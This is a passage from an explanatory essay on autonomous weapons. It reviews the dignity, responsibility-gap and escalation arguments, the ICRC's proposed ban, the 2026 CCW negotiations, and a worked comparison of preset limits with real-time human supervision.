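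Asaro replied that armed forces could use the better machine as an adviser. It would warn a soldier that a target was probably a civilian, and the soldier would decide whether to fire. Where there is time and a working communications link, this may save most of the four lives while leaving the decision to a person. It does not help a crew with one second to decide or a pilot who has lost contact with the drone, and it also fails if people overrule good advice.

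Heyns's other answer was that even if autonomous weapons killed fewer people in each conflict, they might lead to more deaths in total by making it easier for governments to use force. Where the public would not support sending troops, the alternative to sending robots may be to use no force at all. *Crimes of Dispassion* also criticises the claim that such weapons would be more humane, because that claim often rests on an idealised picture of how armed forces would use them. These are good reasons to doubt that the figure would be six instead of ten, but they do not explain why dignity should prevail if it were.

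At that point the disagreement may be about basic values. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Asaro was answering, wrote that one either accepts the moral principle or does not. Asaro thought he could argue for it, because the laws of war already assume that human beings will apply them. He is right about that assumption, but a commander who applies the law before launch also satisfies it. Asaro needs a further moral premise to conclude that a human must decide on each use of force.

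If one accepts that premise, a person would have to approve each attack. Real-time supervision with a veto would not be enough, because an operator who sees a target on the screen and does nothing has not made a considered decision to kill. Heyns's version is looser, since it requires only that a person "somewhere" decide. An officer who sends a munition against a known enemy position has arguably decided to kill the people in it, even if the officer cannot see them.

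Neither version of the argument is very relevant to the ministry's example, because nobody is aboard a hypersonic missile. Asaro himself wrote that a treaty might exempt borderline cases such as defences against ballistic missiles. The argument is strongest when the target is a person, and nearly as strong when it is a crewed tank or aircraft.

### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and another of ICRAC's founders, asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime. Sparrow considered the designers and programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself. He rejected all of them and concluded that sending such weapons to war would be unethical.

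According to the central passage quoted in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017), as a machine becomes more autonomous, the people who designed it or ordered its use have less control over what it does, so it is less fair to blame them. Nobody can punish a machine, so blaming it achieves nothing. An army could hold the officer responsible, but it would sometimes be blaming the officer for "actions over which they had no control".

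Human Rights Watch made a legal version of the argument. It said that a machine has no criminal intent and does not fear punishment, and that its commander would not be directly liable because the weapon had acted independently. Commanders can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crimes, but Human Rights Watch argued that in most cases they would be unable to do either with an autonomous weapon.

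The strength of this argument depends on what "autonomous" means. In *Robots and Respect*, a later paper, Sparrow distinguished a minimal definition, under which a machine does something significant without direct human oversight, from one under which it is a moral agent with free will. A machine that met the second definition could itself be blamed. A munition that compares radar signals with a list has nothing like free will, and it is hard to see why its matching process should excuse the officer who launched it. The gap arises only if a machine is independent enough to excuse its commander but not independent enough to be blamed. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that this combination is incoherent and that autonomous weapons are not morally wrong in principle.

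The usual legal reply is command responsibility, under which commanders may be liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. Heyns saw the appeal of treating a robot like a subordinate, but doubted that commanders would understand its programming well enough to deserve criminal punishment.

It is simpler to hold commanders responsible for their own decision to launch. The ICRC takes this view, noting that a person always decides to carry out the attack, even if people loosely describe the weapon as "deciding". A commander who sends a munition into a crowded town, knowing that it cannot tell a bus from a military lorry, is to blame if it kills bus passengers, whatever the software did. Prosecutors would not need to treat the munition as anyone's subordinate.

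The Ministry of Defence relies on naming in advance a duty holder who should accept the role only if they have enough control over the system. Heyns had earlier suggested a similar idea, along with recording devices on the weapons and a compulsory review of the footage after every lethal use. He also suggested dividing responsibility among several people, or relying more on state responsibility.

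The condition about control answers Sparrow's objection if officials apply it strictly. The duty holder must then refuse any weapon whose behaviour they cannot adequately control, so the weapons that create the responsibility gap never enter service. Naming a duty holder is not enough by itself, because if officials treat the condition as a formality, that person becomes a scapegoat for a weapon they could not adequately control.

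Suppose the radar-hunting munition destroys a bus because the driver's radio resembled a military radar. The commander is to blame if he or she had read a warning about such radios and ignored it, while the manufacturer is mainly to blame if it had hidden the test results. If everyone acted carefully and nobody could have foreseen the fault, no individual has committed a crime, as may also be true when a faulty fuse sends an ordinary shell into a house. The state can still compensate the victims.

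Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, such as those that keep learning after launch. An unforeseeable death would be an ordinary result of using such a weapon rather than a rare accident.

Under the accountability argument, people who understand the weapon must make decisions before launch, and investigators must have records that let them reconstruct what happened, but nobody has to supervise the weapon in real time. A badly designed supervisory role could even make accountability worse, by putting the blame for the software's choice on an operator who had two seconds to object. Asaro made the related point that it is irresponsible to design a system in which people must make lethal decisions without enough time or information.

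### Escalation at machine speed

Asaro also warned that weapons able to start using force without supervision could begin or widen a conflict that political and military leaders did not want. He compared this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points in the Dow Jones index. Each program responded to prices that the others were helping to push down. The comparison illustrates the mechanism well but understates the danger, because a stock exchange can cancel mistaken trades, whereas the sinking of a ship is irreversible.

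Two hostile states might each guard a strait with an automatic system that fires at the source of any attack within ten seconds. One system mistakes a stray drone for an incoming missile and fires at the ship that launched it. The other state's system returns fire, and the two continue to fire at each other. If it takes five minutes to reach a minister with the authority to stop the exchange, the systems will have returned fire 30 times between them.

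The result depends heavily on what people told the systems to do. If each side answers one missile with two, the tenth reply comes after 100 seconds and calls for 1,024 missiles, far more than either side is likely to have there. If each system can fire only four times before it needs new orders, the exchange stops after eight missiles and 70 seconds, without anyone having to intervene. A defence that only shoots down incoming weapons may not escalate at all, which is another reason to treat iPRAW's interceptor more leniently than its counterattacking system.

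Limits set in advance can therefore deal with the fastest part of the problem better than a supervisor can, but they cannot deal with the escalation that may follow. Eight missiles may have killed people on both sides, and leaders who learn of an attack may believe the enemy intended it and order a larger one.

A wargame run by RAND, an American research institute, offers some evidence for keeping human judgement over lethal force. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the game, in which players managed a future crisis with forces that included many autonomous systems. Players signalled resolve by changing how much their systems did without people. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

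The signalling result is perhaps more interesting, because it suggests that leaders may deliberately reduce human control during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous. But a single exploratory game cannot show how likely this is. Its designers decide how the imaginary machines behave, and its players know that nobody will die. People can also escalate a crisis by themselves, so researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with and without the machines, to measure how much the machines contributed.

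This argument is mainly about the decision to use force against another state, so the judgement that matters is that of someone with the authority to make that decision or to stop the fighting. Supervision by a ship's crew may not help much, because a crew could correctly judge every incoming missile to be real, approve every reply and still find themselves in a war that neither government wanted. The argument supports prior political approval for any weapon that strikes back, a cap on the number of engagements and a reliable way to order a halt. It gives little reason to require a person to approve each shot at an incoming missile.

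### Banning weapons that target people

The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons, but not all. Gisel, an ICRC official, told Al-Monitor (2026) in August that bans were essential for weapons whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict and for anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which target human beings directly.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), also from August, proposes treaty language for the second ban. It would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as any weapon whose target profile otherwise represents people. The first part closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. A drone that a pilot has locked onto a particular soldier would fall outside the ban, because the ICRC does not consider it autonomous selection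 when a weapon follows a target that a person has already chosen.

The main reason for the ban is the legal argument about surrender and injury. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that police and security forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also obtain the weapons.

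The ICRC proposes restrictions on other autonomous weapons, including that they target only objects that are military objectives by nature and be used only where no civilians are present. It would also limit the area and duration of their use and the number of strikes, and require effective human supervision with the ability to intervene. For a weapon that nobody can supervise in this way, its position paper calls for a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, with a backup that deactivates it. The ICRC therefore makes some allowance for unsupervised weapons, but its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has no such allowance and would apply even if an operator were watching.

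The history of landmines helps to explain the call for a ban instead of tighter limits. In 1980 states agreed rules for using mines, and in 1996 they added requirements such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines could remain active. These rules were a form of control by parameters. Most states decided that the rules did not protect civilians well enough from anti-personnel mines, and agreed a complete ban on them in 1997. The comparison is imperfect, because a mine can remain dangerous for decades, while a loitering munition lasts only hours.

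The ICRC also argues that bans work best before armies depend on a weapon. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, before either had reached the battlefield. By contrast, some military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their rivals do. Autonomous weapons that target people may already be harder to stop than blinding lasers were. The ICRC says that armed forces typically use today's autonomous weapons against objects, but disputed reports about Kargu-2 munitions in Libya suggest that this may not last.

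A country facing a much larger army has the best case against the ban. Its commanders might want automatic guns to defend a trench at night against a mass infantry assault, in a place that civilians left months ago. A person could switch the guns on and set a narrow field of fire, and the guns might save the defenders' lives. These conditions answer much of the concern about civilians, but not the concern about surrender. Someone or something must still notice when an attacker drops a rifle and raises both hands. If machines became reliably better than frightened soldiers at noticing this, the legal case for the ban would weaken, and its supporters would have to rely more on arguments about dignity.

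The ICRC's proposal would allow a weapon to select a tank, and so in effect its crew, but not a soldier standing beside it. Concern for dignity alone doesn't explain this distinction. It makes legal sense, because a tank is easier to recognise than a soldier and its status is more stable. It makes less sense to someone who believes, as Asaro does, that every use of lethal force needs its own human decision.

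In a 2016 memorandum, Human Rights Watch called for a broader treaty that would ban developing, producing and using weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. It said this control must cover individual attacks, not merely whole operations. As an early precedent, it cited a 1907 convention that required unanchored contact mines at sea to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control.

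A treaty of this kind would also narrow the responsibility gap. Prosecutors could charge a commander with using a weapon without meaningful human control, even if the attack broke no other rule, and would not have to show that the commander foresaw a particular death. But the court would need to know which definition of "meaningful human control" applied. The ICRC's proposed ban is narrower, but a court could apply it more easily because it would ask whether a weapon was designed or used to be triggered by the presence of people.

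In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, said that humanity was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting humans autonomously (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). On 12 November, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act at that month's CCW review conference would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The conference did not agree to start negotiating a treaty, and the ICRC (2026) said it regretted that outcome.

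The draft diplomats were discussing in August did not ban targeting people, and it no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. On 3 December the ICRC's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which urges states to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Britain could accept that prohibition and still let a ship's guns fire automatically at missiles, but it would have to give up the option of letting machines select people as targets, which its 2022 policy left open.

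## Whether existing law is enough, and what states agreed in 2026

Some governments see no need for a new ban or a new standard of human control, because international humanitarian law already governs every weapon. ThePrint reported that Russia and the United States were among those arguing this in March 2026. Like the Ministry of Defence, they would not make real-time supervision compulsory, but they mainly argue that states should apply existing law instead of writing new treaties.

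### The case for relying on existing law

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions set out what attackers must achieve and mostly leave them to decide how. A commander must do what is feasible to verify a target, but may use binoculars, a satellite image or software for this. No rule requires a person to watch a weapon in flight or specifies how recently someone must have checked the target. Commanders are also judged by what they could expect at the time. Singapore's delegate described the legal standard as "prospective and not of perfect prediction" at the final session of the UN Group of Governmental Experts, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026 (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

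In the same debate, the ICRC accepted much of this reading of current law on supervision, but it thinks states need to add to that law through a treaty. It agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but said people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

A fixed standard could also rule out the weapon that is safer for civilians. Suppose the commander in the earlier example wants to destroy the radar while the enemy is jamming all communications. The unit has the radar-hunting munition, which nobody can supervise, and a battery of unguided artillery. A treaty requiring real-time supervision of every autonomous weapon would forbid the munition but not the artillery, because shells do not select targets. The commander could fire 50 shells at the radar's reported position, as long as the expected civilian harm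 was not excessive. Some of the shells might land hundreds of metres away, whereas the munition would have dived on the radar or crashed without exploding.

This is a good argument against requiring supervision in every attack, but it depends on where the radar is. If the radar has moved next to the school, the shells will land in an empty field, but the munition will follow the radar to the school. A more accurate weapon is safer only if its target is still somewhere it would be lawful to attack. The argument also does not apply to every possible treaty, since states could allow unsupervised weapons under strict conditions.

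Governments agree that IHL applies but disagree about what it requires, which is a bigger difficulty for this position. The GGE's draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. Oh Se-jin's article in the Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), describes the argument over this sentence. Israel wanted it changed, arguing that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects. Austria answered that the sentence fully reflected existing law and that the objections were hard to understand. A commander cannot settle the question by looking up the law if two governments with expert lawyers read it this differently.

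The law also varies between countries. Turkey, like the United States, has not joined Additional Protocol I, and told the GGE that it would review weapons according to its own obligations. A new treaty could give the states that joined it a common rule, but it would not bind other states. Austria wanted a common rule when it warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

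The United States has had a formal policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012 (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). The January 2023 version is Directive 3000.09.

The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" fits well with the position that existing law is enough. A commander can exercise judgment before launching a weapon, so the standard does not require anyone to watch it afterwards. The word "appropriate" sets no fixed level, so officials can require different levels for a ship's gun and for a munition that searches farmland. In practice, the directive constrains weapons mostly through its other requirements, which include realistic testing, limits on time and area, and approval by senior officials.

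American policy lets defensive weapons that target equipment under an operator's supervision skip the senior review, but commanders must still be able to exercise appropriate judgment over them. The radar-hunting munition would need the review, because nobody supervises it and it is not defending anything nearby, though a weapon without supervision can still be approved. The American policy spells out some of the differences that matter, while the British policy of 2022 left them to case-by-case decisions.

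The directive is also only Pentagon policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress or any ally. Pressure to change it grew in 2026 as the department pushed to put more AI into weapons. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. In a paper on target selection, Sari (2026) still used the directive's January 2023 text.

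In international talks, American officials have accepted broad statements about human responsibility. CCW states agreed in 2019 that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained", according to Work. That statement is compatible with almost any weapon, since a commander can take responsibility for launching a weapon that nobody will supervise.

### Russia and China

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said that IHL fully applies to weapons that use AI, according to another UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions, and it expected such weapons to bring large advantages that could reduce harm. It called human control an important way of ensuring compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of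 that control.

However, if each state decides for itself which forms of human control are adequate, Russia's support for human control is of little use to other countries. They could not object that a Russian weapon lacks adequate control, because Russia would be the judge of that.

China is harder to classify, because it has supported a prohibition but defined the prohibited weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as those with five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any real weapon has all five. The radar-hunting munition, for example, stops by itself after 30 minutes and does not learn. China could therefore support such a ban and still develop most of the weapons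 that worry campaigners.

At the September meeting, China welcomed the GGE's report and supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW. It wanted states to agree on the next mandate by consensus, which would give every party, including China, a veto.

### The definition that states adopted

CCW states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and the GGE took over the work in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In 2023 the states asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, produced a draft in 2024, and the group revised it over two and a half years. It adopted the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026.

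As EJIL: Talk! quotes it, paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A provisional version from November 2024 covered systems that could "identify and/or select" a target and engage it. The adopted wording covers only systems that can do all three.

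The words "capable of" also broaden the definition. According to a UN transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record shortly before the adoption that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on them. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the definition by calling it a missile defence. Phalanx in automatic mode can engage aircraft as well as missiles, so it presumably counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. Britain had declined to adopt an official definition of its own but joined the consensus on this one.

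In den Bosch also explained when a person's choice of target takes a system out of the definition. It does so if the person chooses a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation that the people planning the attack have identified. If the person chooses only a category, and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the definition still applies. This closely resembles the American distinction between a certain formation of enemy tanks and any tank of a given model. By this test, the definition covers the radar-hunting munition but not a Ukrainian drone that a pilot has locked onto a vehicle.

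The chair called this definition a "working characterization", so states may still change it. It does not determine which weapons are acceptable, and a weapon that meets it can be lawful.

### Control and human judgement

Under the adopted report, as In den Bosch summarised it in September, control and human judgement are necessary to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. The report also specifies how people exercise them and lists relevant measures. The measures developed from earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December. That draft asked states to ensure that:

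- the weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations;
- those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention;
- people can deactivate the weapon in time, and/or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
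- the weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Most of these measures are forms of control by parameters. Only deactivation might need a person to act during an attack, and the draft also accepted an automatic mechanism for that. The radar-hunting munition could meet most of these requirements without a data link, although the commander would still have to anticipate what might happen near the school.

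The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is very close to the British phrase. In the final week, delegates argued over whether to write "control and human judgement" instead. According to Oh, Pakistan had explained the two ideas a year earlier. Human judgement means deciding legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Human control is the ability to act on those decisions, for instance by starting, stopping or redirecting an attack. For Pakistan, control included setting a weapon's area, duration and target characteristics.

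Israel supported the new word order because it thought the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control while the system operates. In its view, people can exercise judgement through design, parameters, planning and the decision to activate a weapon. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. Greece preferred the old wording too, but accepted the change because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

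Britain backed the change with an argument that continues its 2022 policy. Its delegate said that human mechanisms are "only one facet" of the controls a force may need to comply with IHL, and that human judgement is the critical part. Focusing too narrowly on responsibility at one point in a weapon's life could mean overlooking other important controls. Britain wanted the text to explain how commanders carry out their legal judgements through measures applied to the weapon and the environment where they use it. This makes parameters central, but it also means a commander must be able to show which judgement each one serves.

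States did not agree to require real-time supervision. Canada said that people could exercise direct or indirect control, before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of a system. It thought this wording implied constant human control, which would be impossible in air defence when threats arrive within seconds. The Ministry of Defence had used a very similar example in 2022.

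A few hours before the adoption, Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus on the basis of several understandings. One was that the references to control and human judgement do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. No other delegation asked to respond when the chair invited further comments. One country's statement does not determine how others must read the text, but it would be very hard to argue that the consensus included a duty Turkey had just rejected.

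It was less clear how much the listed measures oblige states to do. The ICRC and Egypt argued that all of them were necessary, even if the details varied with the weapon. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC also noted that the text set no maximum area or duration, so a force could say it had limited a weapon whether the weapon was confined to 20 square kilometres for half an hour or 2,000 square kilometres for nine hours. The next question is whether such limits can replace a human supervisor.

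### What the negotiators removed

The GGE reached consensus partly by deleting provisions. The restriction to military objects had already been removed by July 2026, and the ICRC failed to get it restored. The limit on the number of engagements was also removed. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC had asked to restore it because a limited "scale" gives commanders less guidance than a number. Removing the limit hardly matters for a munition that can strike only once, but for a drone with four missiles it takes away the most direct way to stop one approval from covering four attacks.

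In den Bosch deleted a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to a United Nations transcript from 3 September, he explained that some states would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might weaken existing obligations. He left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Restating binding law in a non-binding document is hard because softer verbs can make the law look optional.

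The prohibition on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit was a more serious loss. Besides Israel's legal objection, the United States objected that another paragraph, on using such weapons only in accordance with international law, already covered the point. If the American reading is correct, the deletion changes nothing in law. But commanders would have learned from the deleted sentence, as they would not from a general instruction to obey the law, that before launching a weapon they should ask whether they can predict and limit where it might strike.

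A requirement to review significant modifications to existing weapons was also dropped. This could matter for weapons that run on software, because an update can change how they choose targets without changing anything an inspector would see. Under existing law, states that must review new weapons may still have to review such an update if they consider the updated weapon to be new.

Oh also lists the rule against significant changes to a weapon's target or mission parameters among the deletions. That rule, or some version of it, lasted until the final afternoon, when Turkey recorded its understanding that paragraph 36(d) still allowed autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised. If negotiators removed it, they did so in the last few hours. Control by parameters depends heavily on such a rule, because without one the weapon could change its own limits.

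A June 2026 draft called for autonomous weapons to be sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel said that some of these terms were unclear. The University of Nottingham's representative offered definitions. Traceability, for example, meant recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and actions so that people could reconstruct them. Turkey argued that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that. None of the four terms appears in the final report. According to In den Bosch, the report instead requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

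Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, but still called the common understanding on core elements "no minor feat". That seems fair, because the report gives states a shared definition and a starting list of controls, although it commits none of them to giving up a weapon. Turkey stated that the report created no new legal obligations and that "must" referred only to duties each state already had.

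### The November 2026 Review Conference

The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, and a year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties among them. That is a majority, but under the consensus rule a single opponent can block a decision.

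Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a legally binding protocol, JURIST reported. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States favoured voluntary, non-binding norms. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing international humanitarian law was enough.

Britain had said in September it wanted a new mandate that built on the GGE's results, commanded broad support and kept the work in the CCW. It did not say in that statement whether the outcome should be legally binding. This position was compatible with almost any result of the conference.

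The talks ran past their deadline into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, when states agreed to begin the "elaboration of an international instrument", which the GGE will carry out in 2027 and 2028. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). States will decide whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework after the drafting is complete.

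Switzerland's foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward", and Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The Swiss view has some basis, because the GGE previously had to formulate elements of an instrument and must now draft one. Thöni expected the group to work out which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate. But the states that opposed a treaty in 2026 will have the same veto in 2028, so two years of drafting may produce a non-binding text or none. In September, Austria had warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues, and had urged states to start negotiations.

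Supporters of a treaty can also turn to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), following resolutions in each of the two previous years. The resolution affirms that international human rights law, as well as IHL, applies to autonomous weapons. This was contested in the GGE, where Israel objected to wording that might import obligations from other areas of law. An Assembly committee voted on the subject again in October 2026. However, the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, and Russia regards discussion outside the CCW as counterproductive.

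The United States and China also discussed human control directly when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. As Bessent described it, "involved" could mean a person approving each strike or setting a weapon's parameters the day before.

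## Whether limits set in advance can replace real-time supervision

Setting a weapon's parameters the day before an attack can replace supervision only if the parameters prevent much the same harm. The Ministry of Defence assumed in 2022 that they could. Parameters reduce the number of problems that arise, whereas a supervisor prevents harm by noticing a problem and stopping the weapon.

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, make a more careful case for advance control than the ministry did. Both work at Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, although their paper is not government policy. They write that where jamming, speed or the number of weapons makes supervision impossible, control exercised beforehand may be "the only feasible option", but that planners must have allowed for the legal and moral problems that could come up,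 for example by programming criteria for aborting. The only feasible form of control may still be inadequate, in which case a commander can decide not to attack.

### What each limit does

The ICRC wants supervision as well as limits. It explains that limits matter because a commander has to judge every strike the weapon might make, and can do this only if the number of possible outcomes is small.

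Restricting the type of target reduces the number of things that can trigger an attack. A weapon that recognises an enemy submarine by its sonar signature and shape is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one programmed to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

The area determines how many civilians may come near the weapon, and whether the commander can check the place beforehand. The duration determines how much can change after that check, so it makes sense to measure it from the last reliable observation instead of from the launch. In the earlier example, the report on the radar was an hour old at launch and would be 90 minutes old by the end of the search. Halving the search time would only reduce this to 75 minutes, while sending a reconnaissance drone just before launch would reduce it to about 30.

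Limits on a weapon's target profile, area and duration of use can partly make up for one another. In a 2017 paper on weapons reviews, the group Article 36 suggested that a weapon with a broad target profile might need to be restricted to a smaller area and a shorter time than one with a narrow profile.

A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage even from faults that nobody predicted. But the cap has to cover the whole operation, because 50 munitions limited to one attack each can still hit 50 wrong targets.

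Barring the weapon from changing its own mission protects the other limits. If its software enlarged the area or added a type of target, the attack would differ from the one the commander approved. Software that changes how it recognises targets creates a similar problem. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, discusses the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition whose manufacturer says it learns the features of a target type before the strike. If such a weapon adjusted its own target profile, or the confidence it needed before attacking, it would be harder to tell whether it was applying the operator's legal judgement or changing it.

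Self-deactivation ends the danger when the search is over. The ICRC also wants a backup, because the main mechanism may fail. If each mechanism fails one time in 20, and the failures are independent, one weapon in 400 stays live.

States have already written limits like these into law. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, but exempts some that carry fewer than ten bombs if each bomb detects and engages a single target and has self-destruct and self-deactivation features. The exemption is a useful precedent for control through limits set in advance, though these munitions typically search for a target for seconds rather than half an hour.

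### Twenty vehicles an hour

Suppose a munition with a camera searches farmland for armoured vehicles, and nobody can contact it. Twenty civilian vehicles cross the area every hour, and the software misreads 1 percent of them as targets. If the munition can attack repeatedly, the expected number of wrong engagements is

vehicles per hour × hours × share misread

The expected number of wrong engagements is 0.2 an hour, or 0.1 in a 30-minute search and 2 in a ten-hour search. The chance of at least one wrong engagement is about 10 percent in 30 minutes and 87 percent in ten hours.

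Cutting the search from ten hours to 30 minutes therefore prevents 95 percent of the expected mistakes. A supervisor watching the ten-hour search would have to catch 19 of every 20 mistakes to do as well. This is a strong argument for limits, which also don't depend on anyone staying alert.

A cap of one engagement means that the munition can attack at most one civilian vehicle, however long it flies. But the cap does not make that attack more accurate. Suppose an enemy armoured vehicle crosses every two hours on average, and the software always recognises it. The munition then finds 0.5 real targets and 0.2 false ones an hour, so there is a 29 percent chance that the first vehicle it attacks is civilian. If the enemy has already left, any attack will be a mistake. Commanders still need good evidence that there is something to attack, which a preset limit cannot provide.

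The calculation also leaves out civilians near a real target. If the munition correctly identifies a tank beside a full bus and destroys it, the strike does not count as an error in the formula.

### When the estimate fails

The formula uses 1 percent as the error rate for this search, but that figure may be an average across conditions with very different error rates. Suppose the software misreads 0.1 percent of civilian vehicles in clear weather and 9.1 percent in fog, and that fog makes up a tenth of the test conditions. The average is still 1 percent, but a 30-minute search in fog would produce about 0.9 wrong engagements, nine times the original estimate.

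Errors of this kind also occur together. If ten munitions with the same software search ten such areas on one foggy morning, they would make about nine wrong attacks on average. If each munition could attack only once and no real targets were present, about six of the ten would still hit a civilian vehicle. The commander could add a rule against launching in fog, but only if testers had discovered that fog was a problem.

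Conditions can also change after launch. If shelling starts nearby and people flee by road, traffic might rise from 20 vehicles an hour to 400. A 30-minute search would then produce two expected mistakes instead of 0.1, even if the software worked as well as before. A person with a video link might see the column of cars and stop the attack, while a preset time limit would still allow the full 30 minutes. The main advantage of supervision over limits is that it can deal with some events that planners failed to foresee.

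Better testing would help, but establishing that an error rate is low takes many trials. To be 95 percent confident that the software misreads no more than 1 percent of civilian vehicles, testers would have to show it about 300 of them without a mistake. For a limit of 0.01 percent, they would need about 30,000. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test.

The ICRC argues that weapons of this kind are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because enemies hack, deceive and take countermeasures. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS called for testing that included realistic simulations. According to the ICRC, the version states were discussing in August 2026 mentioned "realistic and variable operational environments". Variety matters because realistic trials in sunshine, however many, would not reveal the problem with fog.

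In June, the ICRC (2026) warned that AI "exponentially increases unpredictability", particularly if it is non-deterministic, meaning it can respond differently to the same input. Unfamiliar inputs are probably a bigger difficulty than randomness. A program that always gives the same answer to the same picture can still be wrong about a picture unlike any in its tests.

In its longer legal paper, the ICRC also considered complex swarms, whose behaviour people could predict only as probabilities. It doubted that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects, and concluded that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. This seems too quick, because artillery officers also rely on probabilities to predict where shells will land. It matters more whether anyone knows the probabilities for the particular place and day of an attack. Artillery crews usually have a good idea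 of how widely their shells will scatter, but a commander may have no comparable figures for a swarm in a village where nobody has tested it.

### The bus that returns to civilian use

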